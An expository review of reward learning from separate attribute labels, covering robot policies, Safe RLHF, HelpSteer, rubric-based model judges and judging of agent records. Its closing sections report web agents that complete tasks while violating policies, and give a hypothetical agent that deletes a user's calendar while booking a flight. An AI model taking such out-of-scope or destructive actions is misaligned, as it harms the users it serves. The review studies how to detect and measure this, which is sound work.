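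To train a policy, the researchers choose a list of attributes, score every recorded run on all of them and standardise the scores by their average and standard deviation. Among clips A, B and C, this gives A a speed of 1.1, a safety of −1.3 and a rule adherence of 0.7. The program writes these numbers into the instruction, so the policy would train on clip A with the text "turn left, speed: 1.1, safety: −1.3, rule adherence: 0.7". It learns to reproduce the recorded actions:

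$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t} \log \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t,\, l_1, \hat r_1(\tau), \ldots, l_K, \hat r_K(\tau)\big),$$

where $\hat r_k(\tau)$ is the standardised score on attribute $k$. The policy copies bad runs as well as good ones, each under its own scores, and a user gets better behaviour by writing higher numbers. The robot then performs the task, annotators compare the new runs, and both models train again.

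This is a form of conditioned imitation, which did worst in Dong and colleagues' comparison of four methods. Torne and colleagues start from a large pretrained robot policy and repeat the cycle with new runs, which may explain why the method works much better for them.

### When labels for "fast" help with "efficient"

In a model with a separate output for each attribute, labels for "fast" don't directly train the output for "efficient". If the model instead takes the attribute's name as an input, labels for either word can help it learn the other, because a pretrained model already represents related words similarly.

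Suppose for simplicity that the model gives each turn two numbers and each name two weights, and that a score is the weighted sum. "Fast" has the weights (1, 0), and pretraining has put "efficient" nearby at (0.8, 0.6). If the model learns from labels for "fast" that A leads B by 2.94 on the first number, and the two are equal on the second, then A also leads by $0.8 \times 2.94 = 2.35$ on "efficient". The model therefore predicts, without any labels for "efficient", that 91% of people will call A more efficient. This is a good guess if people use "efficient" to mean saving time, but it may well be wrong if they mean saving fuel, in which case the model needs labels for "efficient" to correct it.

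Torne and colleagues give this sharing as a reason for using language, but their real-robot experiments don't compare their model with one that has separate outputs. Their simulations used separate outputs and no language, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

There is some evidence that such models don't always treat similar wordings alike. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reworded the task instructions for 2,390 recordings of real robots and counted how often the same recording scored as a failure under one wording and a success under another. When only synonyms changed, this happened for 5% to 59% of recordings with general vision-language models, and for 3% with two smaller models trained to score robot runs. When the rewording described the goal instead of the action, or the reverse, the figures were 16% to 61% for the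 general models and 9% and 11% for the specialised ones.

This supports training the reward model on robot runs, as Torne and colleagues do, rather than asking an off-the-shelf model how fast a robot is. But Jeung and colleagues reworded whole instructions and removed any rewording that changed the meaning, whereas "fast" and "efficient" are not exact synonyms, so a good model should sometimes score them differently. A direct test would take held-out comparisons labelled "fast", ask the model about "quick" and "efficient" instead, and check its answers against new human answers about the same words.

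### Four tasks on a real robot

Torne and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that set a table, plated toast, folded shorts and put a cube into a requested bowl. The results table compares the method with two alternatives. One imitates the demonstrations and the robot's successful runs, so it learns only from success and failure. The other trains the same kind of policy on a single score for overall quality.

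| Task | Pairs judged by attribute | Pairs judged overall | Success: imitation | Success: overall labels | Success: attribute labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 325 | 1,625 | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 295 | 1,492 | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 1,336 | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Cube into bowl | 250 | 800 | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | | | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The paper's headline gain of 38 percentage points (75% versus 37%) comes from the four real tasks, although its abstract attributes the gain to all six, including two simulated ones. The lead over overall comparisons is 41 points.

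That second comparison gives overall labels an advantage. For the table and the toast, annotators gave about as many overall answers as attribute answers, so they had to watch five times as many pairs for the overall labels. Collecting an attribute answer was about 1.85 times as fast, close to what the earlier estimate for a shared screen implies, so the overall labels also took nearly twice as long. For the shorts, where annotators judged ten attributes, matching the number of answers would have taken too long, so Torne and colleagues roughly matched the time instead, giving the overall labels slightly more.

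The cube task inflates the average somewhat. An overall score does not indicate which of three bowls the user wants now, and a policy that ignores the request will be right about a third of the time. Without this task, the averages are 73% for attribute labels, 40% for imitation and 39% for overall labels, so most of the gain remains. Each figure comes from about 20 runs. The gap on the shorts (11 successes against 6) could be luck, but the larger gap on the toast (14 against 2) is very unlikely to be.

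The toast example also shows why asking which run is better overall can fail. In one run the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula and drop the toast. Annotators who have to pick the better run face a choice much like the one between clips A and B.

However, only the toast task clearly tested free naming. The detailed description of the experiments lists predefined attributes for the other three tasks, although according to another passage, annotators for the shorts task wrote their own. Torne and colleagues also didn't repeat the toast task with a fixed list of attributes for comparison. The results are strong evidence for separate labels, but they can't show that letting people choose the names adds anything.

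The names annotators chose suggest that people may not need much freedom. Annotators used 41 names for the toast, which Torne and colleagues sorted into six topics. Plating quality came up 288 times, hygiene 284 times and speed 283 times, in only 295 pairs. Unless people often named the same topic twice for one pair, they judged nearly every pair on the same three things. A researcher could probably have collected much the same data by reading the first 30 answers and writing a list of five or six questions.

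Letting annotators name the attributes themselves should be more useful when the robot's behaviour changes. In the shorts-folding task, early labels were mostly about whether each fold happened, and later ones were about wrinkles and final alignment. If annotators worked from a fixed list of attributes, dropping ties could have caused some of this shift, because once every run folds correctly, most answers about folding are "equivalent" and are dropped.

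### Fast on one peg, slow on the other

One simulated task tested whether a policy could combine attributes in a new way. A robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the demonstrations showed only slow placements on that peg, along with fast and slow placements on the left one. Annotators judged 100 pairs on speed and choice of peg. Torne and colleagues then switched the same policy to the left peg without retraining it.

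| Training | Right peg: success | Steps taken | Left peg: success | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute scores in the instruction | 100% | 253 | 100% | 242 |
| Overall score in the instruction | 95% | 392 | 96% | 391 |
| Attribute scores averaged, no instruction | 90% | 334 | 9% | 292 |

With separate attributes, the robot was about as fast on the right peg as on the left, and faster than any right-peg demonstration. A passenger who asks for "fast and safe" wants the same kind of combination, but the peg task is easier because moving quickly doesn't make the right peg harder to choose, whereas turning quickly leaves less room for mistakes. The method also normally adds the robot's own runs to the data between rounds, so a lucky fast placement on the right peg could have entered the data. That would be a useful way to improve but a weaker test of combining attributes.

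The left-peg results are less one-sided than the paper suggests. It describes attribute scores as the only approach that does well on both pegs, but the policy with a single overall score put the nut on the left peg in 96% of runs, though it moved slowly. A plausible reason is that a low overall score stands for everything annotators disliked, so users can't request the "wrong" peg without also requesting slow movement.

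### Better labels or better use of them

The last row of the table tests a different use of the attribute labels. The program averages each run's scores, and the policy imitates more strongly the runs with a high average. The policy's instruction contains no scores, so a user cannot redirect it to the left peg. Even on the right peg, it is slower than the full method.

In the other simulated task, the robot had to put bread and a can into the correct containers, in the correct order, without dropping either. It succeeded in 84% of runs with the full method, 79% with overall labels and the score in the instruction, and 18% with the averaged scores. The difference between 84% and 79% is well within the variation between training runs. Nearly all the gain on this task therefore came from putting scores in the instruction, and the separate labels had little or no detectable benefit.

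The labels clearly mattered on the real robot, since the policy with an overall score in its instruction averaged only 34%. Torne and colleagues did not test averaged scores on the real robot. The averaging test also changes both the number of scores and the way the policy learns from them. A useful further test would average the attribute scores and put that one number in the instruction. If this did nearly as well as the full method, attribute questions would be valuable mainly as a more reliable way to measure overall quality.

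### Other ways to use language

Guan and colleagues used language in a more limited way, in the versions of their methods that take attribute names as text. They leave better use of the relations between words to future research. With the finer tolerance, using text names raised the global method's success rate from 60% to 70% on the lane change but lowered it from 55% to 25% on the snake. Each attribute had its own labels, so the experiment did not test whether labels for one name help with another.

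Two other projects use free language to learn a single reward. In the first, a user watches one run and says how to change it. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, first train on pairs of runs with a sentence describing the difference, such as "move faster". Training arranges the encodings so that the second run minus the first points in the same direction as the sentence. If $\phi$ encodes a run and $\psi$ a sentence, the loss for one example is

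$$-\log \sigma\big(\psi^\top(\phi_2 - \phi_1)\big).$$

When a user then says "move faster" about a run, the program adds the sentence's encoding to the run's encoding. The sum represents an imaginary, faster run, and the reward model learns to score it higher than the real one. The model also learns that this change matters more to the user than other changes they could have asked for.

Ten people tried this with a real robot that picked up a spoon near a pan, giving 20 answers in sentences and 20 as overall comparisons. On average, they rated the sentence method 24% higher and took 11% less time per answer with it, even though they had to type. However, eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, while only six found sentences convenient. Annotators also had less freedom to name attributes than it might seem, because the training sentences were based on three features that the researchers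 had chosen (speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon), with a language model supplying variations. Hirota and colleagues note that real remarks are often vaguer, such as "Be careful around that stove."

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, keep the overall comparison and add a reason in words. They split a run's encoding into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

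$$\phi = \phi_\parallel + \phi_\perp, \qquad \phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi.$$

The part along the reason has to explain the preference, and one version of the method penalises any difference in reward that comes from the remainder. This is meant to stop the model from rewarding something that merely accompanied the preferred behaviour. In one simulated test, the robot was supposed to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. After the colours were swapped, a model trained without reasons ranked 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 82% for a model trained with them. Using sixteen wordings of the reason raised the 82% to 87%, and giving reasons for only a quarter of the pairs still gave 78%. A program generated all the preferences and reasons, so they had none of the vagueness that people would add.

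The colour problem applies to freeform attributes too. If every fast car in the clips is red, a model can fit all the answers about speed by looking for red cars. Pretraining gives the model some information about what the attribute's name means, but the loss used by Torne and colleagues doesn't force the model to use it. Both single-reward methods instead learn one user's current preferences. If that user later wants less speed but the same safety, there is no separate speed score to lower.

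### What free naming leaves undone

Annotators may use the same word to mean different things. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators use "efficient" to mean quick and 40 use it to mean economical, and that A is quicker but B burns less fuel. If everyone answers correctly, A wins 60 to 40 and leads by only 0.41, the same small gap that overall comparisons of these clips produced in B's favour. The model receives only the word, not the intended meaning. Asking annotators to define each new name in one line, and showing them the names already in use, would prevent much of this confusion.

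Another difficulty is that the policy needs a score for every run on every listed attribute, including those that annotators rarely mentioned. If only 20 labels out of thousands concern comfort, the model will still give every turn a precise-looking comfort score, mostly by extrapolating from other words. The interface could show annotators the names with the fewest labels and prompt them to label those first.

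Annotators also name what they see, so they may never name a rare danger. The toast data contained at most 276 different runs, so a fault that occurs once in a thousand runs had less than a one-in-four chance of appearing. Even if it had appeared, it would have produced only a few labels. A written list can also omit something important. Torne and colleagues begin their paper by saying that a robot setting a table should not point a knife at anyone, but their list of attributes for that task does not include this.

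Finally, someone has to decide which attributes the policy receives. Torne and colleagues suggest picking representative names by hand or merging synonyms automatically. In the table example, annotators also judged speed, carefulness and damage, but the example instruction contains only the placement of four items and the formality of the result, so a user of that policy cannot ask for more care. The reward model could score old runs for "gentle" as soon as someone typed the word, but the policy would need retraining before it could follow the request. The user or someone else must also choose a suitable number for every attribute.

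For the left turn, it would be safest to ask every annotator about speed, distance and traffic rules, and to add a blank text box for anything else. After the first few hundred pairs, a researcher can read what people typed, merge the synonyms, define the names that keep coming up and add them to the fixed questions. To cover dangers too rare to appear in the clips, the researcher has to use accident records and ask people who know the road.

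## Separate attribute labels for language models

Developers of language models also collect separate labels for attributes such as helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. Annotators of text often rate one answer on a scale, whereas annotators of clips nearly always compare two. Anyone can see from two clips which car turns faster, but annotators of text have to check facts such as dates, because errors in them aren't obvious from reading the answer.

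Checking language model answers is slow. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) report in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that workers needed about six minutes per question, whereas Christiano and colleagues recorded three to five seconds per pair of clips. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required annotators to have relevant degrees for science questions and software work experience for code. They encouraged annotators to search the web but banned them from using language models.

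When answers take a long time to read, extra questions add relatively little time. If reading and checking two answers takes three minutes and each judgement takes ten seconds, asking about three attributes takes 210 seconds and asking for one overall preference takes 190. The difference is 11%, compared with 57% for the left turns. This advantage disappears if each attribute needs its own check.

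### Marking three kinds of error

Wu and colleagues had a small language model answer questions using supplied passages. Workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, marked facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support, and noted missing information. A separate reward model learned each kind of error. The relevance model judges parts of sentences, the factual model judges sentences, and the completeness model judges the whole answer. The reward for an answer $y$ is

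$$R(y) = 0.3\sum_j r^{\text{rel}}_j + 0.5\sum_j r^{\text{fact}}_j + 0.3\, r^{\text{comp}},$$

where each $r^{\text{rel}}_j$ and $r^{\text{fact}}_j$ is +1 if the model predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. A further penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point.

For comparison, the same group of workers gave overall preferences between four answers to each question, which also took about six minutes. The completeness model predicted 70.9% of comparisons correctly, and the overall-preference model predicted 57.2%. Because each model was tested on its own kind of label, this shows only that overall preferences were harder to predict.

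When people compared 200 pairs of finished answers overall, they preferred the model trained on separate error labels in 61 cases and the model trained on overall preferences in 49, with ties in the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance. On completeness the count was 39 to 19, which is harder to attribute to chance. Separate labels therefore did at least about as well on overall preference, which the overall labels were meant to capture, and better on completeness.

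The experiment changes two things at once, because the labels identify both the type of error and its location. Location alone can help a lot. In another test with toxicity as the only attribute, scoring each sentence instead of the whole text lowered the average worst toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081.

Raising the weight on the relevance reward from 0.3 to 0.4 shortened answers by about a quarter, but the share of sentences that the factual model classified as correct fell from 82% to 76%. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer because the language model copied large parts of the passages. Each new set of weights required another training run.

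### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), workers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank higher on helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness.

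Two workers agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness labels and 66.5% of the safety labels, compared with 61.7% of other labels that recorded one overall preference. If these figures are the share of pairs on which two people chose the same answer, and there were no ties, one person matched the majority about 81% of the time for helpfulness, 79% for safety and 74% for overall preference. A majority of three overall answers would then be right about 83% of the time. The higher agreement on separate labels fits the case for collecting them, but the gain is far smaller than in the invented example with cars A and B, where agreement rose from 60% to 95%.

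The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harmlessness comparisons train a cost model, $C$, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Dai and colleagues use the safe and unsafe marks to fix the zero point of these scores. For each answer they add

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y)\,C(y)\big)$$

to the loss, where $s(y)$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. A harmless answer with a cost of −2 adds 0.13, and one with a cost of +2 adds 2.13. Zero therefore becomes the boundary between safe and unsafe, which a strength rescaled to run from 0 to 1 doesn't provide.

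Training maximises the average helpfulness score while keeping the average harmfulness score below a limit, and adjusts the weight on harmfulness along the way. On the researchers' test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% for the original model to 2.45% after three rounds. This drop includes the effects of new prompts and more training as well as the labels.

A more direct test used answers from the first round. Training on overall preferences made the model clearly more helpful, but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. That training also lacked the safe and unsafe marks, so we can't tell from this test how much the separate comparisons contributed. Seven fixed weights on helpfulness and cost also did worse than the adjustable weight.

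The limit is only as reliable as the cost model, which misclassified about 15% of test answers in the second and third rounds. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the cost model must score one of two harmless answers as more costly. The marks should still keep both costs below zero, but the paper gives examples of safe answers that the cost model scored as unsafe, and it trains its own cost model on safety labels instead of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the separate comparisons and adds a probabilistic guarantee to the constraint.

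OpenAI combines safety and helpfulness scores differently in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). A safety score of 0 makes the reward 0, however helpful the answer is, and a safe but unhelpful answer also gets a low reward. Multiplying the two scores would have this effect.

### Five ratings against one preference

In Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), people rated 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer. The reward model learns to predict all five ratings by minimising squared error, so a helpfulness score of 3 means the same thing whatever other answers are in the data.

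In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) then released overall preferences for the same pairs, which let them compare formats on the same prompts and answers. Annotators chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. The last column covers RewardBench's difficult chat questions.

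| Training labels | All categories | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Ratings on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Overall preferences, direction only | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Overall preferences, with strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with strength | 93.7 | 85.7 |

With 2,985 test pairs, a score has a sampling error of about half a point, so the first, second and fourth rows are practically tied. Adding four attributes did not produce a better overall judge. Combining one rating with a preference may have helped slightly, perhaps because a preference can separate two answers with the same rating. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings.

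Two features of the experiment favour overall labels. RewardBench scores how well a model picks the better answer, so being able to adjust attributes such as verbosity and complexity separately doesn't raise the score. Annotators also rated all the attributes before stating an overall preference, which may have improved that preference. Labels from people who gave only an overall answer might have done worse.

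In the successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators gave an overall preference and a short written reason. The dataset contains over 40,000 pairs, including code and 13 languages other than English. HelpSteer3-Preference argues that RewardBench had become too easy for the best reward models, some of which scored above 95%. The small differences in the table are worth measuring again on a harder test.

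### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights suit a narrow task better than general conversation. Harmlessness matters more in a question about explosives than in one about fractions. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that chooses weights for each prompt. It first learns to predict ratings on 19 attributes from eight datasets. A small network, the gate, then reads the prompt $x$ and produces weights that are never negative and add up to 1:

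$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y).$$

The gate trains on overall preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, so overall labels still determine how the attributes trade off, even though separate labels determine what they mean. The advantage is that a developer can inspect the weights. The weights depend only on the prompt, so ArmoRM still compares two answers to the same question by a weighted sum, which can miss a good compromise as it did with car E.

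Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ is chosen so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. An overall score can't be corrected this way, because it doesn't show how much of the reward came from length. However, if a difficult question needs a long answer, the correction removes some credit that was deserved.

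ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the Bradley-Terry model it started from scored 83.6. It gained most on reasoning and difficult chat, and lost 2.5 points on easier chat. The overall scores include an extra category of older tests, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the Nvidia table. ArmoRM also trained on more data than the Bradley-Terry model, including labels from GPT-4. GPT-4 supplied some of RewardBench's correct answers too, which may have raised ArmoRM's score. The matched Nvidia experiment is better evidence about the value of attribute labels, and it found that they gave hardly any advantage in overall accuracy.

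### How many dimensions the labels contain

Five columns of labels may not contain five distinct kinds of information, because the attributes can be correlated. If two attributes have correlation $r$ and are rescaled to have the same spread, the difference between them accounts for $(1-r)/2$ of their joint variation. This share is 50% if they are uncorrelated and 0% if they always rise and fall together.

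HelpSteer2 reports the correlations between helpfulness and the other attributes. *COMPASS* (2025) reports other correlations from 3,200 pieces of code written by language models, and *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports some from people's ratings of 776 conversations.

| Source | Attributes | Correlation | Share in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness and correctness | 0.94 | 3% |
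| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness and coherence | 0.50 | 25% |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness and complexity | 0.18 | 41% |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness and verbosity | 0.06 | 47% |
| *Putting HUMANS first* | Response quality and task effectiveness | 0.79 | 10% |
| *COMPASS* | Correctness and efficiency of code | 0.66 | 17% |
| *COMPASS* | Correctness and quality of code | 0.09 | 46% |

Helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 are so strongly correlated that they nearly form one dimension. The correlation was lower in the earlier *HelpSteer* (2023), at 0.85, so the overlap depends on the answers being rated as well as on how the attributes are defined. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that once nearly every answer is coherent, helpfulness depends on whether an answer contains factual errors.

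The annotators' mistakes may overlap too. After filtering, agreement between annotators was 0.79 for helpfulness, where 1 is perfect, and almost the same for correctness. The average of three such ratings has a reliability of about $3 \times 0.79/(1 + 2 \times 0.79) = 0.92$. If helpfulness and correctness were identical and annotators made independent mistakes on each, the two averages would correlate at about 0.92. The reported correlation is slightly higher, at 0.94. This calculation is rough, but it suggests either a halo effect or the simpler problem that an annotator who misses a false statement will overrate the answer on both attributes.

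Low correlations are also ambiguous. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, so in most answers it had little room to affect helpfulness. Noisy ratings also lower correlations, and agreement between people on coherence was only 0.43. *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025) found correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 among nine attributes and took them as evidence that the attributes are distinct. That conclusion holds only if the ratings were reliable enough to show a higher correlation had there been one.

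The number of useful dimensions also depends on whether someone wants to compare models or individual conversations. In *Putting HUMANS first*, ratings of how well a model understood the user correlated with overall satisfaction at 0.67 across conversations and 0.95 across seven models. One score may be enough to rank the models, but separate scores still help explain why a particular conversation went badly.

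People's ratings can also depend on attributes that nobody listed. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the overall ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers. Before rating, these people had said how much seven attributes mattered to them. Features outside the list, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as closely related to the ratings as text measures of the seven attributes.

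People who said that an attribute mattered favoured models that others considered strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on the text measure. Requests about length were more informative, since people who asked for shorter answers gave less credit for length. A developer who wants to personalise a model may therefore learn more from "make it shorter" than from a rating of how much conciseness matters. But personal information improved predictions of people's choices by only 0.13 percentage points at most, compared with 1.11 for a stronger model of everyone's preferences.

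### Written criteria and model judges

Many newer systems replace a fixed list of attributes with a rubric, which is a list of written criteria for a particular prompt. A judge, usually another language model, checks each one. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$f(P,R) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, g_k(P,R),$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if response $R$ to prompt $P$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that checking a mathematical answer against the correct one is the special case with a single criterion. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which combining such checks with rubrics for open-ended questions did better than using either alone.

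Rubrics can be more precise than general attributes because they can require a particular fact or warning. But if every prompt has its own criteria, users have no common scale on which to ask for slightly more of something. Such rubrics are mainly a way to build a better overall reward.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts with paragraphs that people wrote about more than 40,000 pairs of answers. A language model extracts criteria from each paragraph, such as "readability: no", and must quote the supporting words. *RLBFF* keeps a criterion only if the other annotators of that answer mentioned something similar, which reduces 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000. This filter removes mistakes, but it also removes valid points that only one annotator noticed. In a check of 126 examples, the majority of three volunteers agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time.

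They report that reward models trained on these labels can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on matched data. Users can also name the criterion they want applied. The approach resembles the freeform attributes of Torne and colleagues, except that people write about whole answers and a program finds the attributes afterwards.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to judge criteria one at a time. It uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation can determine an unknown quantity. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between two answers on one criterion, and $\beta$ the judge's consistency. If that criterion has weight $\alpha$ in the overall judgement, one comparison of each kind gives

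$$I_{\text{separate}} = \beta^2 p(1-p), \qquad I_{\text{overall}} = \alpha^2\beta^2 q(1-q),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the chances that the first answer wins on the criterion and overall. With three equally weighted criteria and both chances near 50%, the separate comparison gives nine times as much information about the gap. If one answer wins on the criterion 95% of the time while the overall choice is even, the advantage shrinks to 1.7 times. Even that flatters the overall comparison, because the calculation treats the gaps on the other criteria as known.

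The argument assumes that the judge is equally consistent on both questions, and real judges may not be. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested four language models on whether reference texts supported an answer. Judging the whole answer at once was more accurate than splitting it into claims and checking each, by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points on one dataset and 1.75 to 7 points on a second. On a third, splitting did as well or better. Claims are parts of an answer, not attributes of it, so this is only indirect evidence against attribute labels, but it shows that smaller questions don't always lead to a more accurate verdict.

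Softer criteria can be weak evidence of which answer is better. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a judge checks hard rules first and uses general principles only to break ties. About 41% of pairs tied on the rules. In those pairs, the judge's choice matched the benchmark label only 58% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Using a model judge doesn't remove the halo effect either. *The Oracle Has Spoken* (2025) compared explanations from a judge that rated each attribute separately with those from GPT-4, which rated them all in one reply. GPT-4's praise and criticism seemed to carry over from one attribute to another. For instance, high scores for correctly resolving what words referred to came with remarks about following the conventions of dialogue, which is a different attribute.

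In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with rubric scores from each of five judges, and the results differed substantially depending on the judge. Averaging the judges did not beat using the best one alone, but giving confident judges more weight and leaving out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed did, on both a medical and a science test. Like filtering human labels, leaving out these answers risks discarding the difficult cases.

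### Judging an agent's record

An agent that uses websites or other software leaves a record of screenshots, commands and results. Success is visible at the end, but a harmful action may be a single click halfway through. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) therefore had people judge 1,302 records separately for success, side effects and repetition, and asked model judges the same questions.

*RealGUINoise* (2026) has annotators perform the task themselves before judging an agent's attempt. They then label the attempt a success only if it meets every criterion in a rubric. They judge safety against a list of forbidden actions and consequences, and one violation makes the record unsafe even if the agent completed the task. These instructions guard against annotators labelling a record safe because the agent succeeded.

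A single question about the outcome can miss differences in how agents behave while completing a task. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) has annotators answer separate questions about success, route efficiency, side effects and repetition. The paper instructs its simplest model judge to consider whether the agent reached the goal, not the path it took. Such a judge would give full marks to an agent that booked the right flight but also deleted the user's calendar.

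*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) measured this gap for three web agents. On average, they completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy, so 38% of the tasks they completed involved a violation. They completed 18.2% of tasks without a violation when one policy applied, and 7.1% when five or more did. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the gap between the two completion rates is of more lasting interest than the rates themselves.

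Models can sometimes supply the safety labels. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people judged 216 synthetic records against a safety criterion written for each case. They agreed on 210, and a language model gave the same verdict on 202 of those (96%). This figure excludes the six records on which the two people disagreed, and both were specialists on the research team. The result supports using a model to apply a specific written criterion, but it is weaker evidence that a model can answer a general question such as "was this safe?"

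*RUBAS* (2026) has a language model write criteria for tool use, the details passed to each tool, response quality and task completion. It then merges the separate labels into a single number, which the agent receives as its reward during training.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) has a judge compare whole records instead of judging each attribute separately. It argues that this captures preferences that scores for individual records often miss, such as the preference for refusing a dangerous request at once over abandoning it halfway. The judge's verdict contributes up to 3 points to the reward, and correct formatting, which a program can check, contributes up to 2. Excessive length reduces the reward. A list of attributes could also cover the timing of a refusal, but only if someone had thought to ask how much the agent had already done when it stopped.
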